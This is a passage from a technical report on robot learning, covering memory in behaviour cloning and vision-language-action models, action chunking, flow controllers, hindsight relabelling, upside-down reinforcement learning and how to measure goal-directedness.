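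### Recurrent and memoryless cloning on human and machine data

Mandlekar and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of memory depends on who or what made the recordings. Besides their two sets of human demonstrations, from one experienced operator and from six of mixed skill, they used machine-generated data. These came from a controller at successive stages of reinforcement learning, so they mixed good and bad attempts. These are the success rates for controllers that received exact object positions:

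| Task and source of recordings | Without memory | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, machine | 65.3% | 70.7% |
| Move a can, machine | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Move a can, one operator | 95.3% | 100% |
| Move a can, six operators | 86.0% | 100% |
| Put a square nut on a rod, one operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Put a square nut on a rod, six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between arms, six operators | 11.3% | 65.3% |

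Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that memory helps because of how people make decisions. If so, it should help less with machine data, but the table supports this only weakly. The can task is the only one in the table with data from all three sources. On that task, the recurrent network gained 4.0 points on machine data and 4.7 on data from one operator, where it reached the maximum of 100 per cent.

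The number of operators made a clearer difference. With the square nut, the gain from memory was 5.3 points for one operator and 25.3 for six. Perhaps the recurrent network identifies the operator's style from the start of a movement and continues in that style, but the experiment doesn't test this. In the hammer task, however, the gain was 54 points with either source.

Mandlekar and colleagues took 100 recordings of the nut task from the two best operators and added 100 from the two worst. The success rate fell from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent for the controller without memory, but rose from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent for the recurrent network. The poor recordings may have contained useful examples of recovering from mistakes, or the recurrent network may have made better use of twice the data.

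### Action chunks

In action chunking, the controller outputs a short sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out several of them before the controller gets another observation. If the robot carries out ten actions at a time, a 100-step task needs only ten decisions. Reacting less often can reduce errors because the reactions themselves can cause errors.

Suppose the arm's low-level control shrinks any offset from the planned path to 0.9 of its size at each step. The learned controller was trained on few examples of such offsets, and it pushes the hand further out by 0.2 of the offset. If it computes a new action at every step, the offset grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 per step and is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

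Now let the controller output ten actions at once. In the demonstrations offsets fade, so the actions in a chunk are suited to an offset that fades, say to 0.7 of its size per step. The bad pushes are then 0.2, 0.14, 0.098 and so on, in units of the original offset, and the arm's own stability has time to absorb them. After a chunk of ℓ steps, the offset is

2 · 0.9^ℓ − 0.7^ℓ

times its original size. For ten steps this is 0.67, so after 100 steps less than a fiftieth of the offset remains. Chunks of five steps or fewer would still let it grow.

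Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the robot is stable by itself and the chunks are long enough, the total error stays within a fixed multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The robot has to carry out the chunk, because predicting ten actions and using only the first doesn't give this protection. In a simulation of the tool-hanging task, running slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. The controllers received the full state, so the longer chunks can't have helped by making up for hidden information.

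The method fails where small errors grow on their own, as they do when a robot balances a pole. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that, for such systems, no learning method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case using ordinary expert recordings alone, so they add noise. Robot arms usually avoid the problem because fast low-level software holds the hand at its commanded position. Chunks also prevent the learned controller from responding to new observations until the chunk ends. At 20 steps a second, a chunk of ten lasts half a second, which is long enough for the robot to drop a cup.

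### Diffusion and flow controllers

Chunks alone don't solve the vase problem, because training with a squared error over whole chunks still averages the left-hand ones with the right-hand ones. Many recent systems combine chunks with an output method from image generators. A diffusion controller, which Chi and colleagues introduced for robots in 2023, starts from random numbers and removes the noise in small steps until an action remains. A flow controller works in much the same way but follows straighter paths from noise to action.

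To train a flow controller, the computer takes a recorded action a and a random starting point z, and picks a point between them:

a_τ = (1 − τ)z + τa

where τ is between 0 and 1. The network v_θ receives this point, τ and the observation o, and learns to predict the direction from z to a by minimising the average of

‖v_θ(a_τ, τ, o) − (a − z)‖²

When the robot runs, the computer draws a random z and follows the predicted directions, usually in about ten steps. In the vase example, starting points to the left of 0 end near −10 and starting points to the right end near +10. The loss is still a squared error and still averages. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) explains that the random start allows different outcomes for the same observation.

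### How much the newer outputs help

Flow controllers are usually thought to succeed because they can represent several good actions. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 28 common benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*. They compared flow controllers with plain regression, which is trained to minimise squared error and outputs a single action, using the same modern network designs for both. Flow was more than 5 per cent better on only a few tasks, most of which need high precision.

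They also tested whether the flow controllers had learned several distinct actions for the same observation. If a controller had learned to pass a vase on either side, averaging many of its sampled actions would send the robot into the vase. On pushing a T-shaped block, a well-known task with several good solutions, random sampling succeeded in 97 per cent of trials and the average of 64 samples in 95 per cent. On tool hanging, the rates were 80 and 76 per cent. Pan and colleagues suggest that observations contain so many numbers, and demonstrations are so few, that two recordings rarely give conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. A regression network can then go left in one case and right in a slightly different one.

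A further test is less decisive than they claim. They replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a flow controller that had no randomness, so each observation had only one action. Flow still did better than regression, by 72 to 64 per cent. On the original data the figures were 78 and 58 per cent, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. Varied demonstrations may therefore account for a good part of flow's original advantage. The recordings might also favour flow because a flow controller made them.

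These results are hard to reconcile with the 0 per cent that Rahmatizadeh and colleagues measured for squared error. Their controllers were small, produced one action at a time, and received only a few numbers describing the box and gripper, so conflicting recordings for similar inputs were more likely. Averaging also remains a problem in tasks designed to have forks. Jia and colleagues built a navigation task with four routes and found that controllers without randomness tended to settle on one route and sometimes hit an obstacle between routes. Their own controller adds noise mainly at the forks. On four real-robot tasks, it improved the success rate by 16.67 per cent over a flow controller and cut the computing delay by 83 per cent. Diffusion and flow controllers start from random points, but they can still blend different behaviours or lose some of them, according to *MOSS* (2026), which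 proposes linking each type of behaviour to its own region of starting points.

Pan and colleagues attribute flow's advantage, in the benchmarks where it did better, to computing the action in several steps, each with its own training target, and to the noise added during training. They built a controller that predicts an action, then refines it with a network trained on slightly noisy versions of the right action. On a set of ten long simulated tasks, this two-step controller succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.6 for flow and 78.0 for regression. Neither the noise nor the extra step improved on regression when used by itself. All of these controllers fitted held-out recordings equally well, but in unfamiliar situations the flow and two-step controllers produced actions closer to the kind that demonstrators produce. Flow became popular because demonstrators differ, but if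 this explanation is right, it helps mainly when the robot has drifted off the recorded path.

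## How much of the past today's robot controllers remember

A flow controller can represent several good actions, but it can't pick the right one if the choice depends on something no longer in view. In a simulated task called Put Back Block, a robot must move a block from one of four pads to the centre of the table, press a button, and then return the block to its original pad. Once the button is pressed, the camera images look the same whichever pad the block came from. Many of today's large robot models fail at this task because they choose each action using only the current images.

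### From an image and an instruction to a chunk of actions

These models are vision-language-action models, which are large networks that map images and an instruction to robot actions. They are usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text what a cup looks like and what "shelf" means, so the model mainly has to learn from the demonstrations how to move.

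One example is π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024 and which has about 3.2 billion parameters. Pala, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBODIED*, used it to control two arms. One decision works like this:

1. Three cameras each supply an image. A vision encoder divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and turns every patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network can process. Three images make 768 tokens.
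2. The instruction and the readings from the robot's joints become tokens too.
3. The vision-language model processes the images and the words together.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and turns them into a chunk of 50 future actions in ten flow steps, using the larger model's internal signals as a guide. Each action has 14 numbers, seven per arm.
5. The robot carries out the chunk, and the process starts again with new images.

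Earlier models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA produce actions as tokens, much as a language model produces words. π0.5, the 2025 successor to π0, can first predict the next subtask in words and then predict the actions for it.

Nothing passes from one decision to the next except the position of the robot and the objects. One reason is cost. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *NativeMEM*, give the number of tokens in a full visual history as

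V · T · N · M

where V is the number of cameras, T the length of the history in seconds, N the number of frames stored per second and M the number of tokens per frame. With three cameras, two frames a second and 256 tokens per frame, one minute takes 92,160 tokens, 120 times as many as the current images. Another reason is that these models learned to act from single frames, and new memory modules can disturb what they have learned. Common benchmarks also gave developers little incentive to add memory. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which the current view is sufficient, π0 succeeds 94.2 per cent of the time without any.

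Some models keep a short history. RT-1, from 2022, received a few recent images but nothing older. Physical Intelligence's MEM, from 2026, combines recent video with a longer-term written record, according to Wang, Shi and colleagues.

### Why adding the past can make a controller worse

Giving the controller recent observations and actions as extra inputs can make it perform worse, because a demonstrator's last action often predicts the next one well. In a 200-step recording where the arm waits for 50 steps, moves steadily for 100 and holds still for 50, the action stays the same in 197 of the 199 transitions. A controller that always repeats the last action is therefore right 99 per cent of the time on the recording. On the robot, the same controller never moves, because it starts at rest and keeps repeating that action.

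De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this kind of error causal confusion in 2019. Their example was a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on, even though braking causes the light. A network that doesn't see it has to learn from the road instead. In their experiments with Atari games, adding the player's previous action to the screen made cloned controllers play worse. In 2020, Wen and colleagues called controllers that repeat earlier actions copycats. They pointed out that removing the previous action from the input isn't enough, because a network can infer it from successive observations.

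As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained a controller that could run on different subsets of its inputs, then found a subset that worked by querying an expert or doing trial runs. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the controller's internal features, and trained the controller to predict the next action while making the previous one hard to recover.

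Recent systems tend to use simpler precautions. *DIVIDE-AND-REMEMBER* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stores past images but leaves out past actions, citing causal confusion as the reason without testing it. Published results listed in *EvoMem-VLA* (Na, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggest that past actions neither help nor harm much on one memory benchmark, where adding them to π0.5 raised its success rate from 17.9 to 19.7 per cent. Action chunks probably reduce the problem as well, since repeating one action is a poor prediction of the next 50.

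Adding past images can still make a controller less successful. Pala and colleagues gave π0 four frames spaced 50 steps apart, which raised its average success rate on five tasks from 6.4 to 14.8 per cent but lowered its rate from 8 to 0 per cent on one task and from 16 to 4 per cent on another. Wang, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the part of MEM that handles recent video and trained it on their own demonstrations. On a real robot, their version completed the first stage of Put Back Block in 6 per cent of trials, compared with 72 per cent for plain π0.5, although it did much better than π0.5 on a button-pressing task. Copying or a shortage of training data could explain such failures, especially as MEM's designers meant it to learn from far more data.

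### A recurrent memory of fixed size

Several groups returned to recurrent memory in 2026. MemBodied, a system that Pala and colleagues built on π0, carries a matrix S from one decision to the next. Each layer of the action expert has its own 128-by-128 matrix, which stays that size however long the robot runs.

The matrix is an associative memory, which stores a value under a key and returns it when given a similar key. Here both are lists of 128 numbers. The value v combines the chunk of actions the robot has just carried out with the camera images that followed. The key k comes from the network's internal representation of the robot's state. To read the memory, the network computes a query q and multiplies, which gives Sq. To write, it uses the delta rule:

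S_t = αS_{t−1} + β(v_t − αS_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀ

The gate α controls how much of the old content stays, and β controls how strongly the new value replaces it, like the forget and input gates of an LSTM. The model has a separate gate for each row, but single numbers are used here for simplicity. The expression in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the memory currently returns for that key.

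Suppose a matrix with two rows and two columns starts at zero, with both gates at 1. Storing the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0) fills the first column, and storing (2, 2) under (0, 1) fills the second. If the robot later stores (7, 1) under the first key, the rule first removes the old (3, 5). The memory then returns (7, 1) for that key rather than the sum (10, 6), and the second column is unchanged. Keys that point in similar directions interfere with each other, which limits capacity. In a test of a simpler version on two tasks, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent with 32 rows and columns to 55 per cent with 128.

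Pala and colleagues trace their matrix back to Schmidhuber's work in 1992. He described networks that learn to control "fast weights", connections that change while the network runs, as an alternative to ordinary recurrent networks.

MemBodied also keeps a record of the first scene, because new writes to its memory can erase details from the start of a task. It shrinks each camera's grid of 16 by 16 patches to 4 by 4 and leaves this record unchanged until the task ends. The network can look up the relevant parts at each decision.

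Training uses backpropagation through time, as it did for the knot-winding LSTM. The memory changes only once per chunk of 50 actions, so the gradient passes through 8 to 18 updates instead of 1,300.

### What the memory changed

Pala and colleagues tested MemBodied on five tasks from RMBench, a set of simulated two-armed tasks that require memory. These are the success rates over 50 trials per task:

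| Task | No memory | Plain recurrent memory | MemBodied without first scene | MemBodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a block back on its pad | 6% | 18% | 34% | 40% |
| Rearrange blocks | 2% | 22% | 76% | 92% |
| Swap two blocks | 8% | 14% | 16% | 56% |
| Find the right way to insert batteries | 16% | 22% | 30% | 40% |
| Find the right order of blocks | 0% | 8% | 32% | 22% |
| Mean | 6.4% | 16.8% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

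MemBodied's mean is 7.81 times that of the controller without memory and 2.98 times that of plain recurrent memory. The first ratio is large partly because the controller without memory almost never succeeds. The second ratio compares two recurrent designs that both use a 128-by-128 matrix but differ in what they write to it and in how the stored content reaches the action expert.

Recordings of the trials are better evidence that memory caused the improvement. In Put Back Block, both controllers moved the block to the centre and pressed the button every time. The one without memory then chose the wrong pad in 37 of 50 trials, about as often as expected from its fixed preferences among the pads. MemBodied, which has memory, chose the wrong pad in 13. It still failed in 30 trials, often because the arm reached the right pad but didn't let go of the block. In the battery task, 25 of its 30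 failures involved a dropped battery.

MemBodied stores past actions, which Yu and colleagues avoid doing. On three of the tasks, it succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time with images and actions in memory, and 42.7 per cent with images alone. Storing actions did no visible harm here, perhaps because the memory contains only a summary of each 50-action chunk, which leaves little to copy.

On a real robot, the mean success rate over three tasks rose from 3.3 to 26.7 per cent, or from 2 to 16 successes in 60 trials. On LIBERO-Long, the part of LIBERO with the longest tasks, MemBodied reached 90.6 per cent, compared with a published 85.2 per cent for π0. These tasks don't require memory. A record of progress may still help when the current view is sufficient, but MemBodied's training on sequences could also have contributed to the gain. MemBodied did slightly worse than π0 on two of the other three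 parts of LIBERO and equally well on the third.

MemBodied isn't the highest-scoring system on RMBench. The results Na and colleagues list for the same five tasks average 58.4 per cent for Mem-0, which plans subtasks in words, 80.6 per cent for EventVLA, which stores selected frames, and 86.4 per cent for their own system. The training differs too much for a fair ranking. MemBodied was trained for 10,000 steps, using small add-on matrices to adapt the pretrained model, while Na and colleagues trained their whole policy network for 80,000 steps.

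### Compressed states, stored frames and written notes

Yu and colleagues offer a way to define what a memory should keep. Let h be the history, o the current observation, a the demonstrator's action and m the memory. Then

I(a; h | o) = I(a; m | o) + I(a; h | o, m)

The term on the left is the information that the history provides about the correct action beyond what the current observation shows. The first term on the right is the part of that information the memory keeps, and the second is the part it loses. If the history shows which of four equally likely pads the robot should choose, it provides two bits. A memory that narrows the choice to two pads keeps one of them. A memory that perfectly records only how the lighting changed keeps neither.

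A controller can keep this information by compressing it into a state that it updates as it goes, as MemBodied does, or by storing selected pieces of past images. Yu and colleagues' system, Divide-and-Remember, takes the second approach and reduces 512 tokens from frames spread over the whole history to 64. A small network compares 128 tokens at a time and keeps the 64 most useful for predicting actions. It then merges the survivors in pairs and selects again until only 64 remain.

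Yu and colleagues compared both approaches on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that require memory. They built every system on π0.5 and limited its memory to 64 tokens. RB-VLA, a recurrent system, succeeded in 86.0 per cent of trials when swinging an object a set number of times, but in only 0.7 per cent when tracing a pattern shown earlier. Divide-and-Remember, which uses selected images, scored 95.3 and 32.0 per cent on the same two tasks. HAMLET, which compresses each moment into a few learned tokens, did best at stopping a cube at the right time, with 39.3 per cent against 31.3 for Divide-and-Remember. Compressed memories therefore seem better suited to elapsed time and counts than to exact positions, though the swinging results show that selected images can support counting too. RB-VLA took about ten days to train because its updates have to run one after another, while Divide-and-Remember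 took about 20 hours.

The two kinds of memory can work together. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a recurrent state with frames that a network selects as relevant to the task. The system reached 49.2 per cent on RoboMME, compared with a published 44.5 per cent for evenly spaced frames. On a real robot, it swung an object exactly twice in 93.3 per cent of 30 trials, against 36.7 per cent for evenly spaced frames. But it did worse in a shell game (40.0 against 53.3 per cent), where the robot had to follow an object through three swaps of the cups. A frame can show where the object started, but the controller must update that position after every swap.

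NativeMEM compresses individual frames the most, to one token per frame and camera, which would reduce the minute of history in the earlier example from 92,160 tokens to 360. Wang, Shi and colleagues reported 84.0 per cent on five simulated tasks, compared with 32.4 for the best earlier system. Other groups got much lower results with NativeMEM. Pala and colleagues measured 38.4 per cent on their five tasks, and Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 20.5 per cent on RoboMME, barely above π0.5 without memory. The tasks and training differed each time, so these results don't refute the original one, but they suggest that the method is sensitive to how people train it. Pala and colleagues also report a delay of 1,594 milliseconds per decision for NativeMEM and 129 for MemBodied. The first figure adds up the time for encoding every frame since the previous decision, but NativeMEM can do this encoding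 while the robot moves, so the actual wait could be much shorter.

Written notes are a third option. Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a vision-language model to rewrite a short summary of the task so far and to choose the next subtask. A second model, based on π0.5, turned the subtask and the current images into actions. For example, the notes describe a radio's colour and location while the robot approaches it. Once the robot arrives, they record only that it has reached the radio and should now pick it up.

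With notes, the average share of stages completed rose from 30.0 to 40.0 per cent for turning on a radio, and from 41.7 to 63.9 per cent for sorting a package. On a real robot, the share rose only from 62.5 to 66.3 per cent, or one more success in 20 trials at each of three stages. These samples are small, and Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

People can read the notes, so they can tell a planning mistake from a clumsy movement. In the radio task, the controller without notes tried to put the radio down before pressing the button. With notes, it planned the press correctly but completed it in only 10 per cent of trials. The notes can't supply details the model didn't record, even if those details matter later.

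### Why one benchmark produced 38.6 and 82.0 per cent

Two papers from October 2026 report very different results on RoboMME. In both, a single controller learned all 16 tasks in 80,000 training steps, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

To compare ways of choosing what to remember, Yu and colleagues gave every system the same π0.5 base and the same 64 tokens of memory. They used no labels showing which moments mattered. Na and colleagues built EvoMem-VLA on a different vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and trained it using the benchmark's subtask descriptions and labeled boundaries between subtasks. Their controller writes down its current subtask before acting. It can store up to 16 key frames as well as the first and most recent frames, and it uses special tokens to encode what changed between two frames.

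Under these conditions, Divide-and-Remember reached 38.6 per cent and EvoMem-VLA 82.0 per cent. Divide-and-Remember's score rose to 50.1 per cent when Yu and colleagues allowed it 256 tokens instead of 64, so the difference doesn't show that one way of selecting memories is twice as good as the other.

The labels probably account for part of the remaining gap. Na and colleagues measured the effect of the written subtasks only on RMBench, where removing them lowered the success rate on tasks with several past events from 76.5 to 33.0 per cent. Tasks that depend on a single past event used no written subtasks, so their success rate stayed at 84.0 per cent. Removing the change tokens lowered the average over all nine RMBench tasks from 80.7 to 52.3 per cent. But MemER, which also uses subtasks and key frames, reached only 42.4 per cent on RoboMME, so using both doesn't guarantee a high score.

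### Small LSTM controllers in a chemistry laboratory

Small recurrent controllers remain useful where a robot has to react quickly and the task is narrow. *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer LSTMs trained by behaviour cloning for laboratory work such as moving vials, because they need less computing power than diffusion controllers and respond faster. Each network receives 29 numbers describing the robot and the object, with no camera images, and trains on sequences of only 16 steps.

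Jones and colleagues recorded ten human demonstrations per task in simulation and used software to expand them into 4,000. They trained 15 networks per task, each on a random quarter of the data. The robot carries out the average of the networks' 15 proposed actions as long as these roughly match. If more than two parts of the action differ widely between networks for long enough, a controller with hand-written rules takes over. Jones and colleagues set these limits by measuring how much the proposed actions differed during successful runs.

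They report more successes and fewer serious safety violations than with a single network. Still, disagreement is an imperfect warning sign. The networks might disagree only because there are two good actions, as with the vase, or agree on a wrong action because all their training data come from the same ten demonstrations.

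## Copied goals, given goals and chosen goals

In every system described so far, people decided what the robot should achieve, either by choosing what to record or by typing an instruction. A robot that sets its own goals would take over some of this deciding, but how much can vary a great deal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a goal for a learning machine as a compact description of an outcome paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For the cup, the description could be a point on the shelf, and the function could return 1 when the cup stands within 2 cm of that point and 0 otherwise.

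Goals can come from at least five places:

| Kind of goal | Where it comes from | Example with the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Copied goal | It is implicit in the behaviour the system copies | The arm moves as the operator did, and no part of the controller describes the shelf as a target |
| Given goal | Someone supplies it as an input | A person shows the arm a picture of the cup on the shelf |
| Chosen subgoal | The system picks a step towards a goal that people gave it | The arm first aims to get its fingers around the handle |
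| Chosen practice goal | The system picks what to practise, under a rule that designers wrote | The rule favours tasks at which the arm is improving, so the arm practises stacking cups |
| Changed standard | The system alters the rule by which it judges goals | The arm stops favouring tasks at which it is improving and starts favouring quiet ones |

Behaviour cloning produces copied goals, so they need no new technique. The network may also learn a goal that nobody intended, which a later section covers. Given goals and chosen subgoals rely on methods that this report has not yet explained.

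### Giving the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned controller receives a description of the desired outcome, g, along with its observation:

a_t = π_θ(o_t, g)

Given a description of the goal, one network can put a cup in many different places. The description can leave out details. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) expresses each goal as a test that a state either passes or fails. If the test checks only the cup's position, the handle can point in any direction.

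The controllers learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 at every step where the test failed and 0 where it passed. An untrained arm gets −1 at nearly every step, so the reward does little to distinguish good pushes from bad ones.

### Relabelling a failed attempt as a success

Hindsight experience replay treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player who misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn something about aiming from it.

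Suppose an arm has to push a box to the 30 cm mark, and three pushes move the box to 10, 15 and then 20 cm. Each push gets a reward of −1. The computer stores these pushes, then stores them again with the goal changed to 20 cm, which makes the rewards −1, −1 and 0. The second copy contains a success, and the network can learn from it which push moves a box from 15 to 20 cm.

The relabelled copy is valid because the goal affects which pushes the controller chooses, but not how the box responds to them. The method needs a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal. As the arm improves, its attempts end in places that are harder to reach, so the relabelled goals become harder.

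In one test, the controller had to turn one string of ones and zeros into another by flipping one digit at a time. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible strings, so reaching the target by chance is practically impossible. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for up to 13 digits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to push a box, to lift a box to a point in the air, and to hit a puck so it slid to a target out of reach. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of these tasks. With relabelling, it did all three almost perfectly, although the puck task required relabelling with several positions the puck reached later in the same attempt, not only its final one. For lifting, half of the training attempts started with the box already in the gripper, but the researchers later found that they could avoid this by placing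 some of the targets on the table.

Giving partial credit for moving the box closer did not work, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, probably because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward. On a physical robot, the lifting controller succeeded in two of five trials, then in five of five after retraining with small random errors in the observations. Newer methods such as *GCHR* (2025) still build on hindsight relabelling.

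During training, the computer draws the arm's goals at random from a region that the experimenters picked, so the arm does not choose its goals here. A relabelled goal is assigned only after the attempt it describes, so it cannot guide that attempt.

### Learning from unstructured play

Relabelling also works without reward. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, recorded people steering a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. The operators had no assigned task and followed their curiosity. For training, the computer cuts a random window of about a second from the recording and treats its last observation as the goal. The controller learns to reproduce the actions that led there. A window that ends with the drawer half open demonstrates how to get it half open, so nobody has to label the recordings or reset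 the desk.

The same start and end can have different actions between them. A person can get a ball into a cup by placing it, tossing it or bouncing it, which creates the averaging problem from the example with the vase. Lynch and colleagues therefore give the controller a further input, z, a list of numbers that stands for one way of reaching the goal. Two extra networks learn to produce it. The first receives the whole window and summarises what the operator did. The second receives only the first and last observations and learns to predict which summaries are likely. The training loss is

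L = L_π + β · KL(q(z | window) ‖ p(z | start, goal))

L_π measures how poorly the controller reproduces the recorded actions. The KL term measures how far the second network's distribution, p, is from the first network's, q, and β sets the weight of this term. When the robot runs, only the second network is available. It draws a new z about once a second, and the controller follows that z. *DreamFormer* (2026) still describes this ambiguity as a central difficulty of learning from play.

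A single controller trained on about seven hours of play succeeded in 85.5 per cent of trials across 18 tasks. Eighteen separate controllers, each trained by behaviour cloning on 100 demonstrations of one task, averaged 70.3 per cent. The demonstrations took much less time to record, about an hour and a half, but the single controller still reached 71.8 per cent with only 30 minutes of play. Lynch and colleagues attribute play's advantage to its variety. In the same recording time, play covered 4.2 times as much of the range of possible interactions as the demonstrations did, and 14.4 times as much as random movement. All the controllers were tested in simulation, with exact object positions and at the same desk where the play took place.

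At test time, a user gives the robot its goal. The curiosity in the training data came from the human operators. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020) is harder to classify. It describes a controller that learns to imitate play without a goal as input, then generates new play on its own to add to the training data. Nobody gives this controller a goal, and it does not choose one. It outputs what a playful operator would probably do next, so its goals are still copied, even when the sequence of movements is new.

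### A controller that predicts its own subgoals

Mandlekar and colleagues included a hierarchical controller in their 2021 comparison. Much as in learning from play, its lower network learns to reproduce the actions in a window when given the window's last observation as a goal. Its upper network learns to predict, from the current observation, the one T steps later. On the robot, the upper network might predict an observation of the hand closed around the cup. The lower network outputs actions toward this subgoal for T steps, and then the upper network predicts a new one, whether or not the hand has closed around the cup.

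Adding subgoals did not generally improve on memory alone. When trained on one operator's recordings of two arms passing a hammer, the hierarchical controller succeeded 48.6 per cent of the time. That was far better than cloning without memory but well below the plain recurrent network's 71.3 per cent, even though the hierarchy's lower network was also recurrent. The hierarchy did slightly better than the recurrent network (44.7 against 39.3 per cent) when trained on only 100 recordings of the nut task from the two least skilled operators.

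This controller probably does not choose its subgoals, because the upper network predicts where a demonstrator would have been T steps later and does not compare alternatives. A variant, IRIS, comes closer to choosing, because it samples several subgoals and keeps the one that another network, trained on rewards, rates highest. On machine-generated recordings of lifting a cube, which included many poor attempts, IRIS succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time and the plain hierarchy 47.3 per cent. On human recordings, rating the subgoals rarely helped, and in the one-operator hammer task it lowered the success rate to 41.3 per cent.

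### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning methods learn to predict how much reward an action will bring, or adjust the controller directly to collect more. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the desired reward an input to the controller. The controller receives a command such as "collect this much reward in this many steps" and outputs an action.

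The training data come from relabelling past experience. For any stretch of it, the computer adds up the reward and counts the steps. The controller then learns to output the first action of that stretch when given the starting state, the total reward and the number of steps. A record of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. Schmidhuber points out that hindsight experience replay still depends on a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas his method needs only supervised learning.

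*Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. In the starting state, action 1 earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only available action loses 1 point. Action 2 earns 1 point and ends the attempt. The command "1 point in one step" calls for action 2, but "1 point in two steps" calls for action 1, because 2 − 1 = 1. After each step, the command changes to the points and steps that remain. If the command is 100 points in 50 steps and the first step earns 10, the next command is 90 points in 49 steps.

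To improve, the computer sets its commands to slightly more reward than the average of its best attempts so far, then adds the results to the training data. These commands are very simple practice goals, chosen by a fixed rule. Schmidhuber's earlier PowerPlay, covered in the next section, searches for new tasks much more broadly.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the upside-down method with standard algorithms on four simulated benchmarks. It did best on a task from the video game *Doom*, where it clearly outperformed both algorithms it was compared with, and worst on balancing a double pendulum, where it learned slowly and some of its 20 runs failed. When the researchers delayed all rewards until the end of each attempt, most of the standard algorithms failed or became slow or unstable, while the upside-down method kept much of its performance. One controller for a simulated moon lander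 followed commands closely, with a correlation of about 0.98 between the requested and achieved scores. Some other controllers did not produce very low scores on command. Simply adding the command to the network's other inputs gave very inconsistent results, so the researchers used designs that give the command more influence on the network's output.

This kind of relabelling causes problems when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an arm has tried a reliable push 10 times and a wild throw 90 times. The push always reaches the target and the throw reaches it one time in ten, which makes 10 successes for the push and 9 for the throw. A controller that learns only from the successful attempts will choose the throw 9 times out of 19, even though the throw usually fails. New attempts would shift the balance towards the push, but Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general guarantee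 for highly random environments.

Schmidhuber argues that a command could be any condition a computer can check, such as visiting a place at least three times but no more than five. In the experiments, commands specified only an amount of reward and a number of steps.

### Copying the robot so that it learns to copy people

Schmidhuber's 2019 report also proposes a way for robots to learn from films of people, which contain no robot actions to clone. People first copy the robot:

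1. The robot makes some movement, perhaps by accident, and stores its own actions.
2. A person imitates the movement while the robot's camera films.
3. The network learns to output the stored actions when it receives the film as a command.
4. After several rounds, the person demonstrates something new, and the network has to generalise from the film to the right actions.
5. If the result is poor, the person imitates the poor attempt, which gives the network another correct pair of film and actions.

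This is hindsight relabelling with a film as the goal, since whatever the robot did becomes the right response to a film of someone doing the same. It also means that nobody has to work out by hand how a human arm corresponds to a robot arm. Schmidhuber conjectures that it may explain why parents imitate their babies' babbling.

Schmidhuber reports no test of the procedure. The experiments by Srivastava and colleagues do not test it either, because they involved no robots and no videos as commands. *MimicPlay* (2023) tests a related idea. A person plays with the objects by hand for ten minutes per scene, and a planning network learns from the video. A single video of a human or a robot then prompts the planner, whose output guides a separate robot controller. But the results cannot show whether the central step of Schmidhuber's procedure works, because that step requires a person to imitate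 the robot, and nobody does so in *MimicPlay*. Schmidhuber's example task is assembling a smartphone. A robot's accidental movements would look nothing like that, so the person would probably need many intermediate rounds to teach it.

### How to tell whether a system has a goal

The first section defined a goal as an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what counts as organised. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does, an approach he called the intentional stance. On this view, if "it is trying to put the cup on the shelf" predicts a robot arm's movements from many starting positions, the description is justified, whatever happens inside the controller.

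MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes one way or the other. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A mouse that pursues the cheese with some degree of reliability, β, would choose direction d with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β U(d′, s))

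where s is the side the cheese is on and the sum runs over both directions. The measure takes the β that best predicts the real mouse and compares the prediction with a coin toss:

goal-directedness = average of ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/2)

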